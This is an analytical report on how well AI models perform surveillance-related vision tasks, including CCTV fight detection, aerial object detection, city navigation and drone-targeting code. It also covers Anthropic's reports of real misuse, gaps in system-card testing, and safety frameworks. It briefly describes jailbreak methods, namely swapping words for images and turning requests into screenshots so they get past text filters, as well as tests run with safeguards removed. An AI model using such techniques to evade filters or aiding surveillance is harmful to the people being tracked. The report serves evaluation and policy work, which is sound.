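UCF-Crime is the standard test set for surveillance video. It contains long CCTV recordings of 13 kinds of crime, according to *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026). In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), Benschop, Meo and colleagues tested four small open-weight models zero-shot on UCF-Crime and RWF-2000, a set of clips that show either a fight or normal activity. Each model described a clip in words, and a separate text classifier chose the label that best fitted the description.

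The table shows the results for fights. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because accuracy here is the average for the two kinds of clip.

| Model | Accuracy | Normal clips labelled as fights | Fights detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 86.3% | 20.5% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA-3-7B | 83.3% | 8.5% | 75% |
| NVILA-8B | 82.5% | 14.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.3% | 24.5% | 89% |

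These models would raise many false alarms in practice, because fights are rare. If 10 of 10,000 clips showed a fight, VideoLLaMA would detect seven or eight of them and raise about 850 false alarms. An operator would still have far fewer than 10,000 clips to watch, so even a model this inaccurate could let one person monitor more cameras.

Blurring faces lowered accuracy by only 1.8 to 5.0 percentage points, so the models evidently relied mostly on movement and posture. Face blurring may hide people's identities, but it does little to stop software from monitoring what they do. Replacing people's whole bodies with computer-generated ones lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 11.3 points.

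Detecting a fight is also much easier than following one person across many cameras, which is closer to what a stalker or a secret police force would want. Benschop and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and their main results don't include any system trained on such footage. *VESSI* (2026) describes a broader test, VANE-Bench, which used questions about unusual events to test nine video models, partly with crime footage. VANE-Bench also measures how well models answer questions about clips, not how well a working surveillance system performs.

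### Satellite and drone images

Objects in overhead images are often tiny and seen from an unfamiliar angle. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with language models adapted to satellite and aerial images. The general models matched or beat the adapted ones on several tasks without special training. The adapted models remained competitive at finding a described object and at answering questions about high-resolution images.

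Those adapted models are chatbots too, so the comparison leaves out conventional detectors. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) included several in its comparison on 20 sets of images, some of them aerial. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes.

| System | Type | Aerial images | All 20 sets |
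|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet | Detector | 32.3 | 17.2 |
| SAM3 | Detector | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | General model | 9.0 | 11.9 |

Gemini did best overall but trailed the detectors on aerial images, even though it received written instructions and example images and they received only the names of the objects. The detectors had not been trained on these sets either, so the comparison understates what a purpose-built detector can do.

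How well a detector works on overhead images depends heavily on the images it was trained on. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), detectors built for ordinary photos did very badly on aerial ones. One of them, YOLO-World, found 1,269 objects and missed 85,289. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) reports a score of 81.3% on DIOR, a standard set of overhead images, for a detector designed for such images. That score can't be compared with the one in the table because it uses a measure that accepts looser boxes. The variety of the training images matters too. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), a small detector meant to run on drones scored 0.42 out of 1 after training on one drone's images and 0.68 after training on images pooled from several.

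General models also improve greatly with such training. *Earth-OneVision* (2026) tested how often models could draw a box around an object in an overhead image, given a written description of it. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half the total area the two covered. Two small general models, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V-Thinking, succeeded 36% and 60% of the time, and the best specialist model 84%. The paper's own model, a language model with only 2 billion parameters, trained on overhead images, succeeded 94% of the time. Specialised training also greatly improved a small open-weight model's reading of circuit diagrams.

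Satellite images can also be too large for a model to process in full detail. *Beyond Zooming* (2026) reports scores on XLRS-Bench, a test that uses very large images. GPT-4o scored 44.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.1% and the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B 51.1%. A much smaller model that could call several image tools scored 54.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old, and newer models may do better.

Zhan and Yuan (2026), in *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, tested 11 models on images from drones flying low over streets. They found that the open-weight models could not discuss the images accurately and lagged behind closed models. Further training on drone images closed much of the gap. *MM-UAVBench* (2025) found that models had limited success at perceiving such scenes and did even worse at reasoning about them and planning actions.

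### Finding a way through a city

*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires models to plan their movements using what they see. It tested 12 models in a simulated copy of Hong Kong built from the government's 3D maps. At each step, a model received a first-person view and chose an action. It could also open a map that marked its position but showed no route. To succeed, it had to end within 15 metres of its destination after at most 150 steps.

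The table shows results for five of the models. "Recognition" covers questions about what is visible nearby, and "orientation" covers questions about which direction things are in.

| Model | Recognition | Orientation | Short routes | Long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 78.8% | 48.3% | 81.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 46.7% | 75.0% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 3.8% |
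| Claude Opus 5 | 91.3% | 58.3% | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 0.0% |

Success on long routes ranged from 0.0% to 5.0% across the 12 models. The scores differ by steps of 1.25 points, which suggests that there were 80 tasks and that the best model completed four. These are too few successes to rank the models, but they show that none of the models could complete long routes reliably.

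Models that recognised more were not always better at navigation. GPT-5.6-Luna recognised less than the other four models in the table but completed the most short routes. On long routes, more than half the attempts ended closer to the destination than they began. The models often chose a sensible direction, then lost their progress or kept walking into an obstacle. *360CityArena* (2026), a test built from 360-degree videos of real streets, also found that leading models still have serious difficulty understanding and reasoning about cities.

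Human testers completed every task within the same limit, but they were checking that the tasks were possible and corrected any problems they found, so their results aren't a fair measure of how well people would do. The simulation also paused while a model was deciding what to do. The models would probably do worse in a real city, where vehicles would keep moving during that time.

These failures offer little protection against misuse. Anyone who knows the destination can get a route from a navigation app, and a drone flying above the rooftops would avoid many of the hedges and barriers that stopped the models. The results are more reassuring about a device that has to search a city for a person by sight, because that requires the long exploration the models failed at.

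### Writing software for a drone

A model can make a drone more dangerous by writing the software that steers it. In its September 2026 study, Anthropic tested whether models could write software that flew a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle. The vehicle was in view at the start, and the software had to follow it using the drone's camera. After each launch, the model received the result, flight data and camera frames, and could change its code before the next launch.

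Each model had five attempts at each of nine settings, with 12 launches per attempt, or 540 launches per model. The table shows how often the drone hit the vehicle.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, high-visibility vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Low-contrast vehicle | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
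| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Opus 5's overall 20% therefore combines good results in easy settings with almost no good results in hard ones, and it would have been different if Anthropic had chosen another mix of settings.

The figure for each setting is based on 60 launches. If the launches were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the 12 launches in each attempt used successive versions of the same software. Counting every launch also makes the final software look worse than it was, because early failures lower the score even if the model later fixes the problem.

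The test measures programming more than vision. Software that the model wrote tracks the vehicle during the flight, and the model sees only frames from the camera afterwards. When the software misses a low-contrast vehicle, the model might still have been able to find it in the picture. Testers could check by showing the model the same frames and asking it to point to the vehicle.

The ranking of the models supports this view. Both Mythos models were far better than Opus 5 at working out where photos were taken, which Anthropic attributes partly to better vision, but Opus 5 did better here. Anthropic says Opus 5 led mainly because it made smaller changes to its code and tested more before each launch. In a separate test, Sonnet 5's software could not reliably fly a set route in wind even with accurate GPS, a failure that had little to do with vision.

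Vision may still have helped the models find their mistakes. Testers could measure how much by repeating the trials with the flight data but without the camera frames. Anthropic reports no such comparison, so it isn't clear whether this capability depends on vision.

How much danger the software adds in practice is also uncertain. The simulated pictures are much simpler than real ones, and only flights with real hardware could show whether the code would work. But the models had no internet access or human help, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum. It also points out that some drones in use have a dedicated module for tracking a target. The failures with camouflage are weak evidence about such a drone, because the module would do the part that the models' software did badly.

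### Detectors and language models together

A language model can also interpret a user's request and send any search for objects to trained detectors, as in the system described in *RemoteAgent* (2026). On DIOR, the system came within one percentage point of the best specialist model and beat Falcon, a language model adapted to overhead images, by more than 21 points. The gap between the system and the specialist model came from requests that the language model sent to the wrong tool.

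The US military's Maven system divides work in a similar way during war. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software detect and classify objects in drone video, which is a task for specialist detectors. The data company Palantir supplies the current system, which also uses a language model. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* that this model was Claude during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. A language model can combine the detectors' results with written intelligence and answer an officer's questions about them. Public accounts don't show exactly how Maven divided these tasks in any particular strike.

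*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike.

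If outdated intelligence was the cause, a more accurate detector might not have prevented the deaths. A detector can identify a building correctly without showing who uses it now. That information has to come from other sources, and a language model working from an old record could repeat the mistake in a convincing summary.

### What Anthropic found people doing

Much surveillance work involves no pictures. Anthropic tested models on 200 text tasks that required working out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. The posts were artificial and described protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Mythos Preview did best, and Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on all but the hardest tasks. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes. Anthropic cautions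 that the posts were not fully realistic, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting success against real people.

Real operations also relied mostly on text and software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including ten surveillance cases and six involving conventional weapons. In one surveillance case, an Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In another, a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Others used it to translate messages, write reports on dissidents or develop malware.

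Only two of the ten surveillance cases mention photographs, satellite images or building plans. The table shows these and two other cases that involved images.

| Who used Claude | Images involved | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| China-based operators monitoring religious groups | Floor plans, facades and structural diagrams of religious sites | Compiling reports on people and places |
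| An Iran-linked operator | Public military photos, satellite images and number-plate cameras | Tracking US naval forces and designing surveillance software |
| A Russia-based team developing attack drones | Combat footage | Writing and testing drone software |
| A user who believed they were using Kimi | CCTV from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu | Judging whether one person was behaving abnormally |

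Nothing shows that Claude interpreted an image in the first three cases. The Iran-linked operator took the names of US personnel from the text of photo captions and used scripts to search for satellite images. The Russia-based team trained a separate image classifier on the combat footage. Anthropic reports that the China-based operators mapped religious sites, but does not say whether Claude read the floor plans or how the operators obtained them.

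The Chengdu case comes closest to a model watching someone. The user loaded data from a CCTV archive about one person and asked Claude to analyse that person's behaviour. Anthropic believes the user probably had links to the Chinese military. It doesn't specify whether Claude received video frames or written records of the footage, or how Claude answered.

Locating people doesn't necessarily involve images either. In another surveillance case, a China-based operator used Claude to find individuals and Uyghur businesses in Syria. The operator also collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Anthropic does not mention photos in this case, and its own test with tweets showed that messages can be enough to locate people.

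In the weapons cases, apart from the Russia-based drone team, the operators also used Claude mainly to write software and documents, buy equipment or study foreign weapons. Anthropic describes a cell in Yemen that developed guidance software for rockets and missiles and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. These cases again suggest that a model's programming skill currently matters more to such groups than its vision.

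### Is image misuse rare or hard to detect?

There may be few image cases because people rarely misuse a model's vision. The organisations in these cases had access to messages, phone records or government databases, which identify people more directly than a street photo. They could also use specialist tools for visual work, such as number-plate readers. Claude was most useful to them where they lacked programmers, translators or analysts.

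Image misuse may also be common but hard for a developer to notice. An operation that produces daily reports on dissidents leaves thousands of messages with similar instructions and political vocabulary, but a stalker may only need to send one photo and ask where it was taken. That request looks the same as one from a tourist sorting old pictures. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with a buyer of military goods, whose requests each seemed ordinary.

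The published cases don't show how common image misuse is, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel, not the most typical. Even a complete list of detected cases could understate image misuse if it is harder to detect than text misuse. If a developer detected half of all misuse that relies on text but only one in twenty cases that rely on images, ten detected text cases and one detected image case would mean 20 real cases of each. These detection rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones.

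Developers cannot see some misuse at all. The Malian system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the finished product. A China-based operator building software to target air defences also ran a private model alongside Claude. In a fraud case involving fake dating apps, Claude wrote the messages and other companies' models handled the pictures. Anthropic could see the work on the pictures only because it investigated the whole operation.

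The user in the Chengdu case had chosen Kimi, and Anthropic saw the request only because, by its account, Moonshot secretly forwarded it to Claude. The case shows that at least one user tried to have a model other than Claude analyse footage of a particular person, but it doesn't show that there are many more such cases.

For large surveillance organisations, the first explanation seems more likely, because the cases show in detail what they wanted from a model and little of it was visual. For stalkers and abusive partners, the lack of cases is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic looked mainly for organised operations and one person with a photo would rarely stand out. Developers could get a better estimate by having reviewers check a random sample of requests that combine a photo with a question about who or where someone is. However, reviewers often couldn't tell a stalker from a relative,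 and the check would miss anyone running an open-weight model at home.

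## What developers and public bodies test

Sampling real requests can reveal misuse only after a model is released, but developers can also test the model before release, and they report many of the results in system cards. The 2026 cards describe long tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. Tests of abilities such as working out where a photo was taken or matching faces are much harder to find, and some tests that look relevant measure only whether the model behaves properly when someone asks for help.

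### The GPT-4V card

OpenAI's September 2023 system card for GPT-4V covered more of these abilities than one might expect. Over a thousand people had used the model for three months before release, and OpenAI sampled their requests from July and August. In 20% of the sampled requests, users wanted a general explanation or description of a picture and asked questions like "what", "where" or "who is this?", which a stalker could also ask.

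OpenAI ran refusal tests and accuracy tests on GPT-4V. In the accuracy tests, the model chose among five answers, so if it had guessed every time without recognizing anyone, it would have scored about 20%. It scored 0%, which is consistent with almost always refusing to name people.

For photos of well-known people, OpenAI used public collections of celebrities and members of Congress. For private individuals, it used pictures of its own employees, which avoids testing on strangers without their consent. An appendix charts the model's ability in two settings. In one, the model had to find a person among other pictures, given a reference photo, which tests face matching. In the other, it had to name a celebrity or politician from a single photo, which mostly tests memory. Many later studies don't separate these two ways of identifying someone.

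The launched model was also meant to refuse when a user uploaded two photos and asked whether they showed the same person. It seems that this rule was later dropped, or at least not followed consistently. When Sony and colleagues later gave GPT-4o about 4,000 hard pairs of faces, it returned a score for about 94% of them.

For photo location, OpenAI used two public image sets, one of GeoGuessr scenes and one for matching street-level pictures with aerial ones. The card gives no score for either. OpenAI concluded that the model usually couldn't place a picture more precisely than the city, which made it less likely that someone could find a person with the model alone. That conclusion is out of date, since Anthropic's best model located nearly a quarter of 6,000 photos to within a kilometre. Without a score from 2023, nobody can say how fast the ability grew between the two tests.

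For scientific images, the card contains only the comments of outside experts. They found that the model could read complex figures from scientific papers but sometimes merged two labels printed close together, missed mathematical symbols or misread colour coding. It misidentified several illegal drugs from drawings of their chemical structure but occasionally recognised poisonous mushrooms. OpenAI concluded that the model was too unreliable for dangerous work of this kind.

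OpenAI gave weapons little attention because, according to a footnote in the card, image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This may well have been true of a model that confused neighbouring labels. However, the card describes no test comparing the model's performance with and without images, and the claim needs checking again for every model with better vision. OpenAI now tests its models on virology questions that include images.

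The card reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse what it called ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the picture gives no evidence for, such as a stranger's personality type. The model refused 100% of these requests in testing. This result does not show whether the model could infer private facts from real clues, an ability that Tömekçe and colleagues later measured. OpenAI also tested how accurately the model recognised age, race and gender, but it did so to find out whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

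The card discusses how refusals can make the model less useful. OpenAI had worked with Be My Eyes, a service for blind people, whose test group grew from nearly 200 users to 16,000 by September 2023. Many of these users wanted the model to describe the faces of people they met. OpenAI planned to let the model describe faces but not name people. A model that refused to discuss any face would have scored perfectly on a refusal test but denied these users the descriptions they wanted.

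### Vision and surveillance in the 2026 cards

The "Vision" section of the GPT-6 Astra card from September 2026 describes a test of safe behaviour. OpenAI gave the model disallowed requests that combine text and images and measured how often its responses counted as safe. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

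Images in such a test mostly serve to disguise a harmful request or complete it. In 2023, OpenAI built many of its examples by replacing a word with a picture, such as a photo of a knife in place of "kill". It also turned written requests into screenshots to see whether they would get past filters designed for text. These checks are sensible, but they provide little evidence of whether the model could identify the street in a holiday photo. A model with poor vision might even score well because it can't act on a harmful request it fails to recognise.

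One group of test conversations in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers "tracking and surveillance", but the description of the test does not mention images. Policy experts first write a description of an imaginary user, including the user's goals and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then plays that user over several turns and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout, judged against a rubric for that kind of harm.

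In one of these conversations, Sonnet 5 drew up a scheme for profiling people but declined to use it to classify real social media posts. A test like this can show at what point a model refuses, which a question with a single right answer can't. Because the model refused, the test didn't show whether its profiles would have been accurate.

Anthropic substantially revised this set of conversations for Sonnet 5, so older published scores are not comparable. It did not run the new version on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its strongest models at the time, because it had withdrawn them from use after a US export-control directive. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model handled tracking and surveillance worse than Opus 5 but handled biological weapons better.

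How much a decline like that matters depends on the model's skill as well as its willingness. For a harmful request, roughly,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{the model helps}) \times P(\text{the help works}).$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an older model helps with 5% of stalkers' requests and its help works 20% of the time, so it causes harm in 1% of cases. A newer model helps with 8% of requests and its help works 50% of the time, so it causes harm in 4% of cases. A test of behaviour would show appropriate responses falling from 95% to 92%, which looks minor, although the harm has quadrupled. If someone has removed an open-weight model's refusals, it helps with nearly every request, and the rate of harm depends almost entirely on how often its help works.

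The cyberattack chapter of the Sonnet 5 card shows how a developer can measure both a model's ability and the effect of its safeguards. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on known software flaws, Sonnet 5 reproduced the flaw 52.7% of the time with its safeguards off, which measures its ability. With the default safeguards on, it scored 0, which shows how well they worked on those tasks. Anthropic did the same with two other cyber tests.

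Anthropic also tests for influence operations in two ways. It tests conversations, and it has a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training plan and run a simulated covert campaign, to measure what the model can do when it doesn't hold back. The Opus 5.5 card describes that version as more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. A comparable test for surveillance could give the same kind of model photos and ask it to find where they were taken, then repeat the run with the ordinary model and its safeguards. The second run would be harder to interpret than in the cyber tests, because most requests to locate a photo come from harmless users, such as tourists, and a score of 0 would mean that the safeguards blocked them too.

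### Coverage by capability

The table shows what kind of test each developer has published. "Not established" means that a published test is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

| Capability | OpenAI, GPT-4V (2023) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo location | Capability test, no score given | Not established | Capability test, in a separate study |
| Face identification | Capability and refusal tests | Not established | Not established |
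| Personal inference | Refusal test; capability test of age, race and gender only | Not established | Capability tests and a behaviour test, all apparently text only |
| Laboratory images | Expert comments on scientific images | Capability test | Capability test |
| Diagrams | Expert comments | Not established | Capability tests of general skills |
| Video and overhead images | None | Not established | Capability test of drone software, in a separate study |

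Laboratory images are the only area in the table where both developers have a scored capability test on current models, but those scores combine image and text questions. The drone test also measures vision only indirectly.

Developers can measure a relevant skill without treating it as a hazard, as the entry for diagrams shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the chart-reading test Chartography and BenchCAD, a benchmark related to computer-aided design, in its capabilities chapter, next to tests of office work. Those results advertise the model to customers. If a model got much better at reading building plans, the improvement might first appear in a chapter like this, but the tests there would not measure what a burglar or saboteur could do with that skill.

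Two developers are too few to show what the whole industry does. The cards for Google's Gemini 4 and those of the large Chinese developers could look quite different. Among open-weight developers, Reflection tested its first model on virology but used only the questions that need no image. Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, published the most detailed location test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of its own study.

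### Not tested, or not published?

When a system card doesn't include a test result, the developer may never have run the test, may have run it and kept the result private, or may have published it elsewhere. An outsider can often rule out the third possibility by searching, but can't tell the first two apart.

For example, Sonnet 5 was included in the September 2026 study of 6,000 photos, but its card reports only a test of tracking and surveillance in that chapter, with no photo location score. Someone reading the chapter might conclude that Anthropic had never tested this ability.

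Some results are certainly private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on what the company redacts. Developers have particular reasons to hold back results about surveillance. A table showing which chatbot best finds a person's home would be useful to stalkers and embarrassing to the developer. The concern about stalkers is weaker than it sounds, because Bellingcat and several academic groups already publish such rankings, and a developer could release a score without the method behind it.

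Developers may review and edit even outside evaluations before they are published. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this, so readers can take it into account. A developer could also clear up most of the ambiguity about missing tests by listing the abilities it did not test and those it tested without publishing the scores, which would take almost no effort and reveal little.

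The gap also matters because models change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) said that the new models had better vision. They may therefore be better than the earlier Mythos models at identifying where a photo was taken, but the September results can't show whether they are.

### What the safety frameworks track

Developers' safety frameworks explain much of this pattern. They list the risks that a developer promises to test for, and the longest chapters of the system cards cover those risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers what the company considers the most serious, catastrophic risks. The August risk report assesses the risks from misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. None of these risks concerns finding or identifying a particular person.

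OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk had to involve harm that was plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what existing tools could already cause, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability to work out where a photo was taken is very easy to measure, but a stalker using it to find one victim would fall far below that threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had a similar list and added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

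Laws written for the largest models have the same emphasis. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. If a model helped a thousand abusive partners find the people who had fled from them, each case would be a separate incident and fall far below the threshold.

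Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Surveillance and privacy are not among the four.

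They could still fall under the code, because signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The AI Act's definition of a systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and EU law treats privacy and the protection of personal data as fundamental rights. A model that let anyone work out a home's location from an ordinary photo could plausibly pose such a risk. But the developer makes the first assessment and can decide that the harm is too small or too scattered to count as systemic. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both the EU code and the Californian law, so its published tests give some idea of how one signatory interprets these duties.

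Including a risk in the code seems to affect how developers test for it. Harmful manipulation rarely kills anyone directly, but it is one of the code's four risks, and Anthropic has a threshold and a capability test for it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which has no safety restrictions, scored within the range for the second tier of that threshold. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive because the test seems to be saturated and uses simulated targets. Surveillance is not on any such list, and the cards report testing it only as another kind of conversation in which the model should behave well. This compares only two risks, but it suggests that adding surveillance to the code would improve testing more than asking developers to be thorough.

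Other laws address some of these harms by regulating whoever builds or uses a surveillance system. The AI Act bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or CCTV to build face-recognition databases, and data protection law limits what organisations may do with photos of identifiable people. These laws don't require the developer of a general model to find out how well the model can work out where a photo was taken, and they are unlikely to deter a person acting alone at home.

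### Practical reasons for the gaps

Frameworks are only part of the explanation, because refusals are also harder to test for location requests than for explosives. A refusal test needs requests that the model clearly should refuse, and developers can write thousands of those about explosives. "Where was this taken?" has no fixed right response, so Yang and colleagues had to write detailed guidelines for how much a model should reveal. Adding a sentence that makes bad intent obvious, such as a reference to an ex-partner who moved away, gives the test a clear answer but makes it unrealistic, because real stalkers can leave that sentence out.

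Good test photos are hard to get. Developers should not use strangers' private pictures, and public ones may already be in the training data. In 2023 OpenAI used photos of its own employees, which solves the consent problem for faces, though a company's staff may not resemble the people most at risk. Volunteers could supply photos of places they used to live, which would be realistic without revealing where they live now.

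Another, simpler explanation is that many developers treat vision as a product feature. Customers want models that can read a chart or describe a room, and teams measure those skills to show progress. The people responsible for catastrophic risks may never see the results, and the people responsible for usage policy mostly test conversations. This is a guess about how the companies work, but it would explain why Anthropic's cards contain both a vision chapter and a surveillance test without connecting them.

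### Should mass-casualty harms come first?

Developers have good reasons to test for weapons risks first. A pandemic could kill millions and can't be undone, whereas each case of stalking harms a few people. Because such disasters are rare, developers can't wait for evidence from real cases and have to rely on tests. Another reason is that if free or commercial software can already find people, a chatbot that uses vision to do the same may add little risk, and developers' effort is better spent testing for abilities that don't exist elsewhere.

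This last argument is stronger for faces than for places. Face-matching software is far more accurate than the general models in published tests, and anyone can use it through services such as PimEyes. The argument has weakened for photo location because the best general models now match or beat specialist systems on a stranger's photo. General models are also easier to get hold of, since many abusive partners already have a chatbot on their phone and few would install a research program.

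The number of users also affects the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 tries each year to find someone who is hiding from them. If the model raises the success rate of those 2,000 attempts from 5% to 20%, 300 more people are found each year. An attack that would kill a million people and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of 100 deaths a year. Most people who are found are not killed, so on these figures the rare attack could still be worse. Somewhat different guesses would reverse the order, and no one has measured the numbers used in either estimate.

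Developers mostly don't have to choose between the two kinds of test, which makes that uncertainty less of an obstacle. The biological tests are expensive because they need people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the Mythos 5.2 card describing an exercise with 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in another about rare earths. Most said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. If all 32 had worked the full 16 hours, the exercise would have taken 512 hours, not counting grading.

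A photo location test needs no participants once the photos exist, and a computer can score it by measuring how far each guess is from the true location. Anthropic has already built one and could run it on every new model for the price of processing 6,000 images. Developers who put mass-casualty harms first have good reason to spend more on them, but that priority is a poor reason to leave out a test this cheap. The argument is weaker for tests that would need a trial with people, such as one measuring how much a chatbot helps someone track an ex-partner compared with the tools they already have. Those trials would compete with biological ones for money and staff, so developers could reasonably run them less often.

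Adding such tests could lead developers to make models refuse harmless requests. If a developer reports a high location score, critics may press it to make the model refuse, which would also affect journalists and blind users. Developers should therefore publish the score with a measure of how often the model turns away harmless requests. Anthropic already does this for policy violations in general. Without any special instructions, Sonnet 5 gave a harmless response to 96.65% of harmful single-message requests and declined 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Both figures are averages over 16 policy areas, so they don't show how often the model does either on questions about people's whereabouts.

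### Public bodies

Governments could fill some of the gaps, since they have no product to sell and can ask for access that academics don't get. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has funded research on finding where photos were taken. Grainge and colleagues' comparison of 25 models and Privacy International's report on the social risks both came from a UK-funded project. This publicly funded work addresses a harm that the frameworks leave out, but the researchers worked as outsiders, using models that anyone could buy access to.

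The institute also tests models itself. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card lists the institute's results under alignment, the chapter on whether the model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR evaluated the same model on AI research, under an unpaid agreement limited to that subject. These outside testers had early access to one of the strongest models in the world, and the work he lists addressed risks that Anthropic's own framework already covers. They may have good reasons, since the institutes have small teams and only someone with such access can properly study a misaligned model.

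NIST's work on face matching is the largest government testing programme for any of the abilities in the table. It tests specialist software, largely for border agencies and other buyers, and measures whether a product is accurate enough to use. A test of dangerous capabilities would instead measure how much harm a private person could do with a product, and would have to include the chatbots that people use at home.

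NIST's approach would work well for testing photo location, because NIST keeps its test images private and lets developers submit their systems. A public body could collect new photos from volunteers across many countries, never publish them, and run each leading model on the same set. With 2,400 photos, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of two percentage points, compared with about 14 for Bellingcat's 52 photos. The public body could also use the set to test specialist tools and open-weight models with their refusals removed, which system cards typically leave out. It would need to replace the photos from time to time, because a developer that processes them on its own servers has effectively seen them.
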